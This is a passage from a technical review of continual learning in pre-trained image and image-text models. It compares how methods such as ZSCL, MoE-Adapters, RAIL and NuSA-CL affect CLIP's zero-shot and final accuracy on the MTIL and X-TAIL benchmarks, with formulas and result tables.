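Adapting once gains up to 6.6 points on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-A, the best version gains about 1 point and the worst loses 7, perhaps because the changes suited the first ten classes but not the other 190. Results also depend on task order again, because the order determines which task the model adapts to. When Thede and colleagues repeated RanPAC's procedure with different task orders, results on birds and cars varied so much that they did not report an average.

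ACL does better on both datasets, but it no longer keeps the model frozen between tasks. Before each task, it computes the average features of the new classes and then trains the whole model for one pass over the data with the loss

loss = −log [ exp(cos(h*(x), μ_y) / 0.1) / Σ_k exp(cos(h*(x), μ_k) / 0.1) ]

Here h*(x) denotes the image's features during adaptation, y is its correct class, and the sum covers the classes of the current task. The loss falls as the image's features move towards the average of their own class and away from the averages of the other classes. The averages μ are computed with the model before adaptation, which discourages the features from moving far. The model then stays frozen while the classifier learns the task.

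Lu and colleagues also added ACL to six existing methods. It raised final accuracy by 0.4 to 7.9 points on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. On ObjectNet, it improved five methods but lowered the accuracy of the sixth, MOS, by 2.7 points. Restricting the adaptation to the first task gave lower scores.

### Pruned Adaptation Modules

Yildirim, Yildirim and Vanschoren (2026), in *Pruned Adaptation Modules*, questioned whether continual learning needs a large transformer. In ResNets pre-trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they froze the first three of the four main blocks and gave each task its own copy of the fourth. After one pass over the task's data, they removed the 96% of the copy's channels with the smallest weights, then trained and froze the rest. Each task added about 600,000 parameters.

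The table gives final accuracies in per cent. Parameter counts are totals after 20 tasks on CIFAR-100. The EASE method trains a separate adapter for each task.

| Method | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODA-Prompt, transformer | 146 | 81.5 | 71.4 | 68.4 | 25.4 |
| EASE, transformer | 110 | 86.0 | 75.7 | 86.5 | 34.8 |
| Pruned modules, ResNet-18 | 15 | 88.5 | 65.8 | 83.7 | 64.8 |
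| Pruned modules, ResNet-152 | 56 | 93.8 | 79.0 | 88.4 | 77.2 |

The largest ResNet beats every transformer method in the comparison on all four datasets, with about half the parameters of EASE. The smallest ResNet also beats them all on CIFAR-100 and Cars, but scores well below EASE on ImageNet-R. The comparison omits RanPAC, which reached 90.3% on CUB-200 and 77.5% on Cars in McDonnell and colleagues' ten-step tests.

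The way the system chooses a module at test time makes the result less impressive. It runs a batch of test images through every module, averages each module's confidence over the batch, and uses the most confident module for all the images. This can work only if the images in a batch come mostly from one task. A module that is slightly more confident on its own task will then nearly always be chosen, because averaging over many images removes most of the noise, so the batch effectively reveals the task. Yildirim and colleagues found that giving the system the correct task made almost no difference, which fits this explanation. A fair comparison with methods that classify each image separately would require the system to choose a module for each image.

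### How much of the score comes from pre-training

The nearest-class-mean rule is the same for every model, so it makes the contribution of pre-training easy to see. Bayle and colleagues used it on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and got 53.5%, while Janson and colleagues got 83.7% with ViT-B/16. The 30-point difference comes entirely from the model's size, architecture and pre-training data, which included most of the categories in CIFAR-100.

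One can measure what a method adds by how much it closes the gap between the nearest-class-mean score and the score from full fine-tuning on all classes. By the figures that McDonnell and colleagues collected, L2P scores 84.6% on CIFAR-100 and closes 12% of the gap, while RanPAC scores 92.2% and closes 85%. On Cars, L2P closes 1% and RanPAC 81%. Judged only by their CIFAR-100 scores, the two methods look fairly close together, and both are far above the 33.6% of sequential fine-tuning.

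Even RanPAC's gain depends heavily on pre-training. On Cars, it scores 40 points higher than the nearest-class-mean classifier, with 28 of those points coming from a better classifier on unchanged features and 12 from adapting the model. Janson and colleagues therefore argue that real progress requires methods that keep improving the features as tasks arrive, and benchmarks different enough from the pre-training data for those improvements to matter.

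## Sequential fine-tuning of image-text models: how zero-shot accuracy falls

Methods that keep improving the features as tasks arrive may damage abilities the model already had. With CLIP, researchers can measure this damage directly by testing the model on tasks it has not yet been trained on.

### The MTIL experiment

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP on the 11 MTIL datasets in sequence, with no protection against forgetting. They trained on each dataset for 1,000 steps, with 64 images per step. This covered the 1,020 training images of Flowers about 63 times, but only about three quarters of the 87,003 in SUN397.

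Earlier benchmarks mostly split the classes of a single dataset. *Stabilizing the Modality Gap* (2025) argues that varied domains test zero-shot ability more cleanly, because learning one task is less likely to improve another by accident. It therefore uses task-incremental training, as MTIL does.

In the alphabetical task order, the first of two, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on tasks the model had yet to learn (Transfer) from 69.4 to 44.6, a loss of more than a third. It raised the final average over the 11 tasks (Last) from 65.3 to 77.3. The whole sequence used only 704,000 images, about as many as 21 steps of CLIP's pre-training.

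The paper's text misstates two of these results. It reports a 9.4-point drop in Last, but the tables show that drop in Avg, from 65.3 to 55.9. For the second order, it gives a Last score of 65.3, but the scores for the individual datasets average 67.4.

### Losses on individual tasks

The table shows accuracies in per cent for seven of the datasets. "Before" is the average accuracy over all the stages between the start of the sequence and the task's own training. "End" is the accuracy after all 11 tasks.

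| Dataset | Untrained | Before, first order | Before, second order | End, first order | End, second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 64.7 | 20.5 | (learned first) | 77.3 | 24.0 |
| Flowers | 71.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 71.1 | 44.3 |
| Food | 88.5 | 57.7 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 67.3 |
| Pets | 89.0 | 60.8 | 57.9 | 92.9 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.2 | 46.0 | 37.7 | 65.8 | 88.1 |
| EuroSAT | 54.9 | 35.6 | 26.6 | 88.9 | 81.0 |
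| MNIST | 59.4 | 44.1 | 59.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 |

In the first task order, accuracy fell by 44 points on Cars, 36 on Flowers, and 12.5 on textures, which started at only 44.6%. Accuracy seems to fall most on tasks that require fine distinctions between similar classes, though Aircraft and textures also had less accuracy to lose.

The final scores also obscure poor results on some datasets. In the first order, the model trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 images but finished 2.4 points below the original pre-trained model on that dataset. Its accuracy on Food also ended below the starting point. In the second order, accuracy fell on Cars, Food, Pets and Flowers. The average rose by 2.1 points only because of large gains on digits and satellite images. Over the other nine datasets, it fell by 4.7 points.

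### Task order

Final accuracy on cars was 77.3% when it was the tenth task and 24.0% when it was the first, as expected if later tasks overwrite earlier ones. But position does not explain everything. Flowers came near the middle of both orders, yet its final accuracy was 71.1% in the order ending with pets, cars and scenes, and 44.3% in the order ending with textures, satellite images and the tiny pictures of CIFAR-100. Training on ordinary photographs at the end may restore some of the model's ability to recognize flowers.

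Stage-by-stage scores for one of Zheng and colleagues' partly protected models support this idea. Training on MNIST's handwritten digits cut its accuracy on Pets from 83.3% to 50.4%, on Cars from 51.7% to 24.4%, and on Flowers, which it had already learned, from 96.1% to 66.3%. After the next task, Pets, accuracy on Flowers recovered to 87.5% without any new flower pictures. Qin and colleagues also saw an unprotected model's accuracy collapse at the MNIST stage in both task orders.

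Training on tasks other than digits also lowered accuracy. In the second order, the model was trained on Cars, Food and MNIST before Pets, and its accuracy on Pets averaged 57.9% across those three stages. If Cars and Food had done no harm, the average would have been at least 59.3%, even if accuracy had fallen to zero after MNIST.

Sun, Barbato and colleagues (2026), in *TASSO*, tested task order more systematically, using eight datasets that did not include MNIST. They made eight orders by repeatedly moving the first task to the end. With plain fine-tuning, final accuracy ranged from 68.7% to 78.0%. It was highest when EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, came first and lowest when it came last.

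The order with the lowest final accuracy also had the smallest loss of zero-shot ability, 16.5 points, compared with up to 24.8 in the others. This is probably because the satellite images came last, so training on them could lower accuracy only on tasks the model had already learned. Sun and colleagues count each task's largest drop before its own training, which is a harsher measure than the average drop used for Transfer. Their eight orders also share most of their neighbouring pairs of tasks and are a small sample of the 40,320 possible orders.

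### Many small tasks

Splitting the same data into more steps can do much more harm. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on CIFAR-100 in the class-incremental setting. The table gives final accuracies in per cent, including results for two older continual-learning methods, LwF and iCaRL.

| Steps | New classes per step | Untrained | Plain fine-tuning | LwF | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 48.0 | 71.0 |
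| 20 | 5 | 65.7 | 43.1 | 40.6 | 64.6 |
| 50 | 2 | 65.9 | 18.9 | 32.9 | 59.1 |

With 50 steps, plain fine-tuning left the model's accuracy 47 points lower than with no fine-tuning. Each step contained images of only two classes, so the model could do well in training by favouring those two, and it saw no examples of how they differ from the other 98. Even iCaRL, which stores old examples, finished below the original pre-trained model with 20 or 50 steps.

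More steps did not always lower accuracy further. On Tiny-ImageNet, the model first learned 100 classes together and then another 100 in 5, 10 or 20 steps. Plain fine-tuning finished at 46.7%, 41.5% and 44.6% respectively, compared with about 65% for the original model before fine-tuning. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet learned in ten steps, it finished at 70.7%, only 4 points below the original model. Accuracy therefore depends on the data and the size of each task as well as the number of steps, and these experiments do not separate the three.

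### Why replay does not protect zero-shot ability

LwF, short for "Learning without Forgetting", uses distillation. While the model learns a new task, it must also reproduce the outputs that the previous version of the model gives for the new task's images. iCaRL combines distillation with replay. Both methods predate CLIP. These are their MTIL scores:

| Training | Transfer, first order | Last, first order | Transfer, second order | Last, second order |
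|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 65.3 | 65.4 | 65.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.6 | 77.3 | 46.6 | 67.4 |
| LwF | 56.9 | 74.6 | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| iCaRL | 50.4 | 80.1 | 50.9 | 71.6 |

In the first order, iCaRL had the best final accuracy but still lost 19 points of Transfer. Training on the stored aircraft and flower pictures penalises changes that would make the model misclassify those subjects. The stored pictures include no cars until the model reaches that task, so training can make the model worse at matching car images to the right names without raising the loss. Replaying CLIP's original data would cover far more subjects, but those data are private.

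*COMET* (Woo, Park and Kim, 2026) distinguishes CLIP's original alignment of images with text from the alignment it acquires in later training, and warns that protecting one can damage the other. In these terms, iCaRL's stored examples mainly protect the acquired alignment, though they may begin to protect the original one too as they become more varied. With iCaRL, accuracy on Cars before the model trained on that task averaged only 31.9%. The same average for SUN397, the last task, was 60.5%, less than 5 points below the original CLIP's accuracy.

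LwF lost less Transfer than iCaRL, but its Last score in the first order was lower than that of plain fine-tuning. It did much worse with little data. In a version of MTIL with five training images per class, Qin and colleagues report a final average of 46.5% for LwF in the first order, almost 19 points below the model before fine-tuning. Its final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 17.9%, even though it had been trained on that dataset.

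### When the model is not told the task

MTIL gives the model the source dataset of each test image, which a deployed system would often not know. *Advancing Cross-domain Discriminability in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced X-TAIL (Cross-domain Task-Agnostic Incremental Learning), a benchmark that withholds this information. It uses ten of the MTIL datasets, leaving out CIFAR-100 because many of its classes overlap with classes in the others. The model trains on 16 images per class and must choose among all 1,100 class names at every stage, including those of tasks it has yet to learn. Because the list never grows, a fall in accuracy cannot come from having more names to choose from, as it can in ordinary class-incremental tests.

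Removing the hint makes the task harder even before fine-tuning. The pre-trained model averages 58.5% on X-TAIL, compared with 65.0% on the same ten datasets in MTIL. EuroSAT drops from 54.9% to 36.7%, probably because SUN397 adds names for similar landscapes. The two studies must also differ in some other way, because accuracy on Cars rises slightly, from 64.7% to 66.1%, and extra class names cannot raise accuracy.

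Xu and colleagues give no result for plain sequential fine-tuning, as their "Fine-tune" score of 80.1% comes from training on all ten datasets together. Among the older methods, LwF cut Transfer from 62.4 to 47.7. iCaRL kept it at 61.7 but learned little, with a final average of 64.0%. On Flowers it finished at 65.5%, 2 points above the original pre-trained model and 30 below joint training. A high Transfer score can therefore simply mean that the model has hardly changed.

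Sun and colleagues ran plain fine-tuning with and without the hint. Without it, the model had to choose among 694 names, and its final accuracy averaged 73.9% instead of 75.2%. The loss of zero-shot ability was almost the same, 21.4 points against 21.2. Most of the damage in their experiments occurred even when the model had only the right dataset's names to choose from, so it did not come from confusing one dataset's classes with another's.

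### Other data and training settings

Qin and colleagues also trained CLIP on the six image styles of DomainNet, one after another, and plain fine-tuning lowered Transfer from 57.9 to 51.3. This drop is smaller than on MTIL, as one might expect when every task has the same classes. Last also fell, from 60.8 to 56.1, so the model was worse at the six styles after training on all of them than before.

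The size of the loss also depends on how the model is fine-tuned. Using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, He and colleagues fine-tuned the same CLIP model on CIFAR-100 in ten steps, with no other protection against forgetting. Its final accuracy was 77.0%, about 10 points higher than before fine-tuning, whereas Zheng and colleagues' full fine-tuning had ended at 53.2%.

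Training fewer weights does not by itself prevent zero-shot accuracy from falling. When Qin and colleagues added a single unprotected adapter to a frozen CLIP and trained it through the MTIL sequence, Transfer fell by 20 points to 49.0, compared with a loss of 25 points for full fine-tuning. Last reached only 72.5.

Sun and colleagues' own results show a similar difference. In one task order, their plain fine-tuning baseline lost 24.8 points of zero-shot accuracy, while their method with both protective components removed lost 11.6. Final accuracy was nearly equal, at 76.2% and 76.9% respectively. Training settings probably caused the difference. The 25-point drop therefore applies to CLIP under one training procedure, and a different procedure may halve it without any explicit protection.

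### Limits of the design

Each MTIL result is one point on a trade-off between Transfer and final accuracy, similar to Ramasesh and colleagues' forgetting frontier. Zheng and colleagues searched over learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, but a single pair of scores cannot show how much Transfer a method would keep at a different final accuracy.

Transfer also covers only the tasks in the sequence, all of them small classification datasets, and accuracy on other datasets can be much worse. He and colleagues tested several continual learners on other datasets after training them on CIFAR-100 in ten steps. Two of them, PROOF and RAPF, reached 76.3% and 79.0% on CIFAR-100, up from 66.7% for the original CLIP. On the full ImageNet, which they had not been trained on, they scored 11.2% and 15.2%, compared with 64.4% for the original CLIP. Testing only on CIFAR-100 would not have revealed this loss.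 Both methods add parts trained for the sequence, so these figures do not show how plain fine-tuning would affect accuracy.

The results on MTIL, DomainNet and Sun and colleagues' eight orders all come from CLIP ViT-B/16, a model from 2021, so they don't show whether newer or larger image-text models lose as much zero-shot accuracy. Ramasesh and colleagues found that larger pre-trained image classifiers forgot less of a task they had just learned, but the study did not measure zero-shot accuracy. Newer models also have higher zero-shot scores on many of these tasks, so their accuracy could fall further.

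## Tests of methods that protect zero-shot accuracy

Researchers have tried to prevent the 25-point loss of Transfer on MTIL by keeping the model's outputs or weights close to the original's, by adding modules to a frozen CLIP, and by limiting which weights can change. An ideal method would keep Transfer at or above the original's 69.4 and bring Last close to 89.2, the mean for separately fine-tuned copies of CLIP.

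### Staying close to the original's outputs

ZSCL, the method of Zheng and colleagues, uses distillation to keep the model's image-text similarities close to the original CLIP's on unrelated reference images and texts. If the original gives text j the probability q_j for a reference image and the current model gives it p_j, the penalty for that image is

L_img = −Σ_j q_j ln p_j

A matching penalty, L_txt, compares the probabilities of the images for each text. The total loss is

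L = L_CE + λ (L_img + L_txt)

where L_CE is the ordinary classification loss on the new task and λ sets the strength of the protection. Suppose the original gives three texts probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the current model gives the same probabilities, L_img is 0.80, its lowest possible value. If the current model drifts to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, L_img rises to 1.01. (The paper prints p and q the other way round, presumably by mistake. That version would reward the model for putting all its probability on the original's favourite text.)

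Zheng and colleagues varied one component at a time. The first row shows their default, which uses the original CLIP as teacher, 100,000 ImageNet images, and the ImageNet class names as texts.

| Change from the default | Transfer | Last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 83.0 |
| Teacher is the model saved after the previous task | 53.9 | 80.7 |
| Images from a single ImageNet class | 53.1 | 80.5 |
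| Images of flowers | 54.7 | 80.8 |
| Images from the current task | 56.7 | 80.2 |
| Class names from the current task as texts | 51.8 | 82.0 |
| Randomly generated sentences as texts | 58.7 | 83.8 |
| Sentences from image captions as texts | 58.9 | 84.0 |

The original model is a better teacher than the latest one, probably because the latest one has already drifted and copying it preserves the drift. Varied images also work better than narrow ones, although images from the current task protect Transfer equally well and are worse only on Last. The choice of texts matters more, and the best choice scores 7 points higher on Transfer than the worst. Random sentences do almost as well as real captions, so the texts apparently need to be varied but not meaningful.

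Small differences in these tests are probably noise. Transfer was 57.8 with 10,000 reference images, a point higher than with 100,000. Changing what the penalty compares makes a larger difference. Transfer was only 47.6 when Zheng and colleagues penalised changes in the feature vectors instead of changes in the pattern of similarities.

Distillation on general images gives weak protection where two classes are hard to separate. He and colleagues compared the model's image-text similarities before and after an update, using images of classes it had already learned. Under ZSCL and a similar method, the similarities changed most for images far from their own class's text vector, near the border with the new classes. This is partly because of the softmax function. When a model chooses between an old and a new class and gives the old one probability P, a small change in the similarities shifts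 P in proportion to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for an image on the border, where P is 0.5, and about 0.05 where P is 0.95. Their method, SeGP-CL, therefore slightly alters some of the new task's images until the previous model associates them with an old class, then applies distillation to the altered images.

### Staying close in weights

WiSE-FT, an earlier method for fine-tuning on a single task, mixes the original weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

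θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The best α depends on the task. In a sequence of tasks, mixing in the original weights after every task also shrinks the changes learned from earlier tasks. With α = 0.5, each mix halves those changes, so after ten more tasks only about a thousandth of a change would remain unless later training restored it. Zheng and colleagues found that mixing with the weights from the previous task worked better than mixing with the original weights. Even so, WiSE-FT alone reached a Transfer of only 52.3 and a Last of 77.7 on MTIL.

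ZSCL instead keeps a running average of the weights at regular intervals during training:

θ̂_t = θ_t / (t + 1) + θ̂_{t−1} × t / (t + 1)

Here θ_t is the latest value of a weight, θ̂_t is the running average, and θ̂₀ is the starting value. Suppose that a weight starts at 1.0 and training moves it to 1.6, 2.2 and 2.8:

1. θ̂₁ = 1.6 / 2 + 1.0 × 1/2 = 1.3
2. θ̂₂ = 2.2 / 3 + 1.3 × 2/3 = 1.6
3. θ̂₃ = 2.8 / 4 + 1.6 × 3/4 = 1.9

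The result is the ordinary mean of all four values. For a weight that drifts steadily, as here, it equals WiSE-FT with α = 0.5. A weight that moves quickly and then settles, say from 1.0 to 2.6, 2.8 and 2.8, averages 2.3, much closer to its final value than to its initial one. The average therefore depends on how the weight moved during training, and no one has to choose α.

The last component of ZSCL is a penalty on the squared change in every weight, Σ(θ_i − θ̄_i)², where θ̄ are the reference weights. Zheng and colleagues measured how much each component adds:

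| Training on MTIL | Transfer | Last |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.6 | 77.3 |
| Distillation | 58.9 | 83.8 |
| Distillation and WiSE-FT with the best α | 61.7 | 83.3 |
| Distillation and running average | 62.2 | 84.5 |
| Distillation and weight penalty | 67.6 | 83.2 |
| All three (full ZSCL) | 68.1 | 83.6 |

Distillation contributes most, followed by the weight penalty. The running average adds 3.3 points of Transfer without the penalty but 0.5 with it. The penalty also makes new tasks harder to learn. Final accuracy on Aircraft is 46.0% without the penalty and 40.6% with it, compared with 62.0% for a copy fine-tuned on Aircraft alone.

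ZSCL also performs well in the second task order, where it loses only 1.2 points of Transfer and finishes at 83.4, against 67.4 for plain fine-tuning. It needs a lot of computation because both models must process the reference data at every step. In *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models*, Jo and Kim (2025) report that it takes 47 hours of GPU time, compared with 13 for plain fine-tuning, plus 10.5 GB of storage for the reference data and extra model. It also does poorly with little data. With five images per class, its Last score is 67.4, only 2 points above CLIP without further training.

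### Adding modules and choosing between them

If CLIP's own weights never change, its zero-shot ability remains available, and the difficulty becomes deciding when to use it. Yu, Zhuge and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models via Mixture-of-Experts Adapters*, add 22 small adapters, called experts, to each layer block of a frozen CLIP. Their method, MoE-Adapters, works as follows:

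1. Each new task gets its own router, a small network that picks two experts for an input and weights their outputs.
2. After each task, the method freezes the experts that the task used most. Later tasks can use them but cannot change them.
3. Each task also gets an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the features of that task's images. It usually does this badly for other kinds of image.
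4. At test time, the system compares the reconstruction errors of all the autoencoders. If every error is above a threshold, the original CLIP classifies the image. Otherwise the image goes to the router of the task with the lowest error.

On MTIL, this gives a Transfer score of 68.9 and a Last score of 85.0. Adding experts without adding routers did not help. Transfer was 44.1 with 22 experts and one shared router, but 68.1 with only two experts and a router for each task. The versions with one router apparently sent every image through the adapters, since a working selector would keep Transfer near 69.4 regardless of the number of experts.

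Scores on individual datasets suggest how often the selector is wrong. Images from an unlearned task should go to the original CLIP, so any departure from CLIP's own score means that some went elsewhere. Accuracy on EuroSAT before training on that task averaged 49.9%, compared with 54.9% for the original CLIP. When Yu and colleagues trained three times as long on each task, Last rose to 87.4, but this EuroSAT accuracy fell to 41.4%. Adapters probably classify misrouted images less accurately as they become more specialised.

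Yu and colleagues found that the selector also makes the opposite mistake, treating some pictures of pets as unfamiliar even after training on Pets, so the model does not use what it has learned about them. Final accuracy on Pets was 89.9%, hardly better than the original CLIP's 89.0%, although an adapter trained on Pets alone reached 94.1%. They acknowledge that using one threshold for all tasks will cause more errors as the number of tasks grows.

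Misrouting has lowered accuracy more on X-TAIL, the benchmark that does not identify each image's source dataset. In *Advancing Cross-domain Discriminability in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models*, MoE-Adapters scored 19.2% on EuroSAT and 20.0% on MNIST before training on them, compared with 36.7% and 46.7% for the original CLIP. Woo and colleagues repeated the test with full training sets and again got 19.2% on EuroSAT, but 50.2% on MNIST, so the low MNIST score depends on how the modules were trained.

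The same paper that introduced X-TAIL proposes RAIL (Regression-based Analytic Incremental Learning), which uses CLIP's own answer to make the choice. RAIL fits a ridge-regression classifier to the frozen image features, much as RanPAC does, and classifies an image in two steps:

1. The original CLIP chooses among the class names of all tasks, learned and unlearned.
2. If its choice belongs to an unlearned task, that is the final answer. If it belongs to a learned task, RAIL takes a weighted sum of the classifier's scores and CLIP's, and gives the class with the highest total.

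This rule cannot lower accuracy on unlearned tasks. If CLIP classifies an image from such a task correctly, the class it chose belongs to an unlearned task, so RAIL keeps that prediction. Transfer on X-TAIL is therefore 62.4, the same as the original CLIP's. On MTIL the guarantee is trivial, because the system is given the task and can use the original CLIP until it has learned that task.

RAIL can still fail on tasks it has learned. If CLIP mistakes a satellite image for a scene from SUN397, the last dataset to be learned, RAIL doesn't use the classifier it trained on satellite images. By the reported averages, accuracy on EuroSAT, the satellite dataset, was about 82% over the stages after the model had learned it, but 87% at the end, when no unlearned classes remained. RAIL's final average across all ten datasets was still higher than that of CLIP fine-tuned on them together (82.4% versus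 80.1%), with 16 images per class in both cases.

The more accurate version of RAIL stores the features of every training image and a table of similarities between all pairs of images. The table grows with the square of the number of images. With 16 images for each of 1,100 classes, it has about 310 million entries, twice the number of weights in CLIP.

Woo and colleagues' method, COMET, aims to reduce the harm done when a router picks the wrong expert. It trains a separate small CLIP, or expert, for each task and encourages its attention over an image to resemble that of related earlier experts. After ten tasks, the router sent 2.6% of test images to the wrong expert, which still classified 52.5% of them correctly. The attention training raised accuracy on misrouted images by 10.8 points. Even though it merges some experts, the system stores 551 million parameters after ten tasks, over three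 times as many as CLIP, but it uses only about 145 million of them for a typical image.

### Restricting which weights or directions change

Another option is to train only a small part of the original model. Zhang, Janson and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming General Knowledge Loss with Selective Parameter Update*, chose about 3% of CLIP's parameters to train for each task. They considered only the first of the two layers in each feed-forward block, which earlier research had linked to detecting patterns in the input. These layers hold about a third of all parameters. For each weight in them, they averaged the gradient of the new task's loss over a sample of images, then trained only the weights with the largest averages.

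Changing each weight by a small amount δ_i changes the loss by about Σ g_i δ_i, where g_i is the gradient for weight i. If one weight has a gradient of 2 and another a gradient of 0.1, decreasing the first by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.02, while decreasing the second by the same amount lowers it by only about 0.001. The model therefore learns more from the same amount of change when the first weight is trained.

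In tests by Zhang and colleagues on six datasets, accuracy on new tasks rose by up to 7%, and accuracy on a separate control set of varied images fell by 0.97%. They did not use MTIL, so this loss is not directly comparable with a drop in Transfer. The control set has an advantage over Transfer because it lies outside the training sequence.

Jo and Kim restrict directions instead of individual weights. Their method, NuSA-CL, uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix W as a sum of patterns, each linking an input direction to an output direction with a strength σ. Before each task, the method keeps the strongest patterns, enough to account for 95% of the sum of the σ² values, and leaves them alone. It trains only within the weak directions that remain:

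ΔW = U M Vᵀ

U and V hold up to 128 weak output and input directions and stay fixed during the task, while training changes only the small matrix M. After the task, the method adds ΔW to W and repeats the procedure for the next one, so the model stays the same size.

Suppose a 4 × 4 matrix has four patterns with strengths of 10, 5, 2 and 1. The squares of these strengths are 100, 25, 4 and 1, which add up to 130. The first two account for 125 of this, or 96%, so the method doesn't change those two patterns. M is then a 2 × 2 matrix with 4 trainable numbers, whereas ordinary training would change all 16 weights.

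On MTIL, NuSA-CL reached a Transfer of 68.6 and a Last of 82.8. When Jo and Kim let U and V change during training, the scores fell to 62.6 and 77.3, so keeping the restriction throughout training helps. The choice of starting directions for low-rank training also matters. In one comparison, accuracy on learned tasks later fell by an average of 2.6 points with the weakest directions, 4.4 with the strongest and 4.6 with random ones.

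Jo and Kim call the weak directions an approximate "null space", a term that can suggest more protection than these directions give. A small σ means that the original weights respond weakly to an input direction, but familiar images may still have a component in that direction, and if they do, ΔW changes their features. Jo and Kim prove a bound on the overlap between old and new weights, and they acknowledge that it doesn't cover the model's predictions. The evidence that the method protects zero-shot accuracy is therefore experimental.

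Weak directions could also run out, though after ten tasks the layer with the fewest left still had about 314, more than twice the 128 that each task uses.

### The methods compared on MTIL

The table uses the first task order and the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. Every method is given the class names of the dataset each image comes from, but methods with separate modules must still select a module, and most of them do this from the image. Jo and Kim report the results for plain LoRA (low-rank training without protection), InfLoRA and DIKI. Qin and colleagues report the results for GIFT, a 2025 method that distils on synthetic images, and for their own 2026 method, DIMoE-Adapters, which adds an expert when training becomes unstable and removes experts that contribute little.

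| Method | Extra or stored data | Parts added to CLIP | Module chosen by | Transfer | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | None | – | 69.4 | 65.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | None | None | – | 44.6 | 77.3 |
| WiSE-FT | Earlier weights | None | – | 52.3 | 77.7 |
| Plain LoRA | None | None after merging | – | 63.9 | 79.9 |
| InfLoRA | Summary of past gradients | None after merging | – | 66.2 | 83.6 |
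| ZSCL | 100,000 images, texts, original model | None | – | 68.1 | 83.6 |
| NuSA-CL | None | None after merging | – | 68.6 | 82.8 |
| DIKI | Statistics for each task | 1.8 million parameters | Task statistics | 68.7 | 85.1 |
| MoE-Adapters | Tiny-ImageNet images | 60 million parameters | Autoencoders | 68.9 | 85.0 |
| GIFT | Synthetic images | None | – | 69.3 | 86.0 |
| DIMoE-Adapters | Feature clusters for each task | Experts and routers | Feature clusters | 69.3 | 89.0 |
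| RAIL, five images per class | Features of training images | Classifiers | Given task | 69.4 | 77.9 |

RAIL's Last score is not comparable with those of the other methods, which were trained on the full training sets. With five images per class, MoE-Adapters finished at 76.1 and NuSA-CL at 75.4.

DIMoE-Adapters comes within 0.2 points of separate fine-tuned copies on Last and within 0.1 points of the original CLIP on Transfer. By these measures, MTIL is nearly solved for a system that can keep adding modules. If the model must stay the same size and keep no data, NuSA-CL is the best of these methods. It took 1.2 GPU hours, about a fortieth of ZSCL's time. Its Transfer score was slightly higher than ZSCL's, but its Last score was 0.8 points lower.

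Without any explicit protection, plain LoRA avoids 19 of the 25 points of Transfer that full fine-tuning loses. The gains of a new low-rank method should therefore be measured from LoRA's 63.9 rather than full fine-tuning's 44.6. The setup also matters, because Yu and colleagues' single unprotected adapter, also a LoRA module, had a Transfer of only 45.0.

The ranking changes without the hint about the dataset. On X-TAIL with 16 images per class, ZSCL had a Transfer of 59.0 and a Last of 63.4, MoE-Adapters had 56.0 and 70.5, and RAIL had 62.4 and 82.4. Much of the apparent success of ZSCL and MoE-Adapters on MTIL depended on knowing which class names were relevant.

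The methods also differ in accuracy after long training sequences. After training on CIFAR-100 in 50 steps of two classes each, MoE-Adapters reached 75.2%, NuSA-CL 71.9% and ZSCL 67.4%, compared with 65.9% for CLIP without further training. Yu and colleagues used a single router for all 50 steps, so the MoE-Adapters result doesn't test the selector.

### Does learning one task improve the untrained ones?

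If learning earlier tasks improved a model's zero-shot accuracy on later ones, its Transfer score on MTIL would rise above the original CLIP's 69.4. No method in the table clearly exceeds this. Qin and colleagues report 69.5 for DIMoE-Adapters trained on five images per class, but to two decimal places the scores are 69.45 for DIMoE-Adapters and 69.39 for the original CLIP, which is no real difference.

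Several of these methods send unfamiliar images to the original CLIP by design, so their zero-shot accuracy can differ from CLIP's only when they misroute an image. Misrouting sometimes raises accuracy. With five training images per class, MoE-Adapters scored 69.0% on MNIST before training on it, almost 10 points above the original CLIP, but it lost about 6 points on Flowers and 7 on EuroSAT. Yu and colleagues leave improving on CLIP's zero-shot ability to future research.

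Methods that change CLIP itself exceed its original zero-shot accuracy on some tasks. GIFT gained 10.5 points on MNIST and 2.5 on SUN397 before training on either, but lost 7.0 on Cars and 5.5 on EuroSAT, so the average hardly changed. ZSCL gained 2.4 on MNIST and 1.6 on SUN397. These gains may not come from the earlier tasks, because both methods also trained on reference images. A control trained on the reference images alone would show whether the earlier tasks contributed.

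COMET's Transfer of 62.6 on X-TAIL looks like a clearer success, although much of the gain could come from its experts learning to imitate a larger model, the original ViT-B/16 CLIP. In the same study, that model averages 61.5 on these tasks, and the smaller CLIP from which the experts start averages 57.1. The biggest improvement is hard to explain even with imitation, because training on aircraft alone raised accuracy on Caltech101, a dataset of common objects, from 75.6% to 89.3%, 15 points above the larger model.

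Woo and colleagues' medical sequence gives better evidence that learning can carry over. The model trained on chest X-rays, then on a set of microscope images of tissue, and then on a second tissue set called NCT100K. Its accuracy on NCT100K averaged 40.5% over the two stages before it trained on that set, compared with 17.0% for the small CLIP model before any of this training. All the other methods in the comparison scored below 2%. If training on the X-rays made no difference, accuracy on NCT100K after the first tissue set must have been about 64%. The two tissue sets share several classes, such as tumour and fat, so the model was applying what it had learned to new images of partly familiar things. On MTIL, where the tasks have little in common, the methods mostly avoid losing accuracy.

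### Stable zero-shot predictions and forgetting

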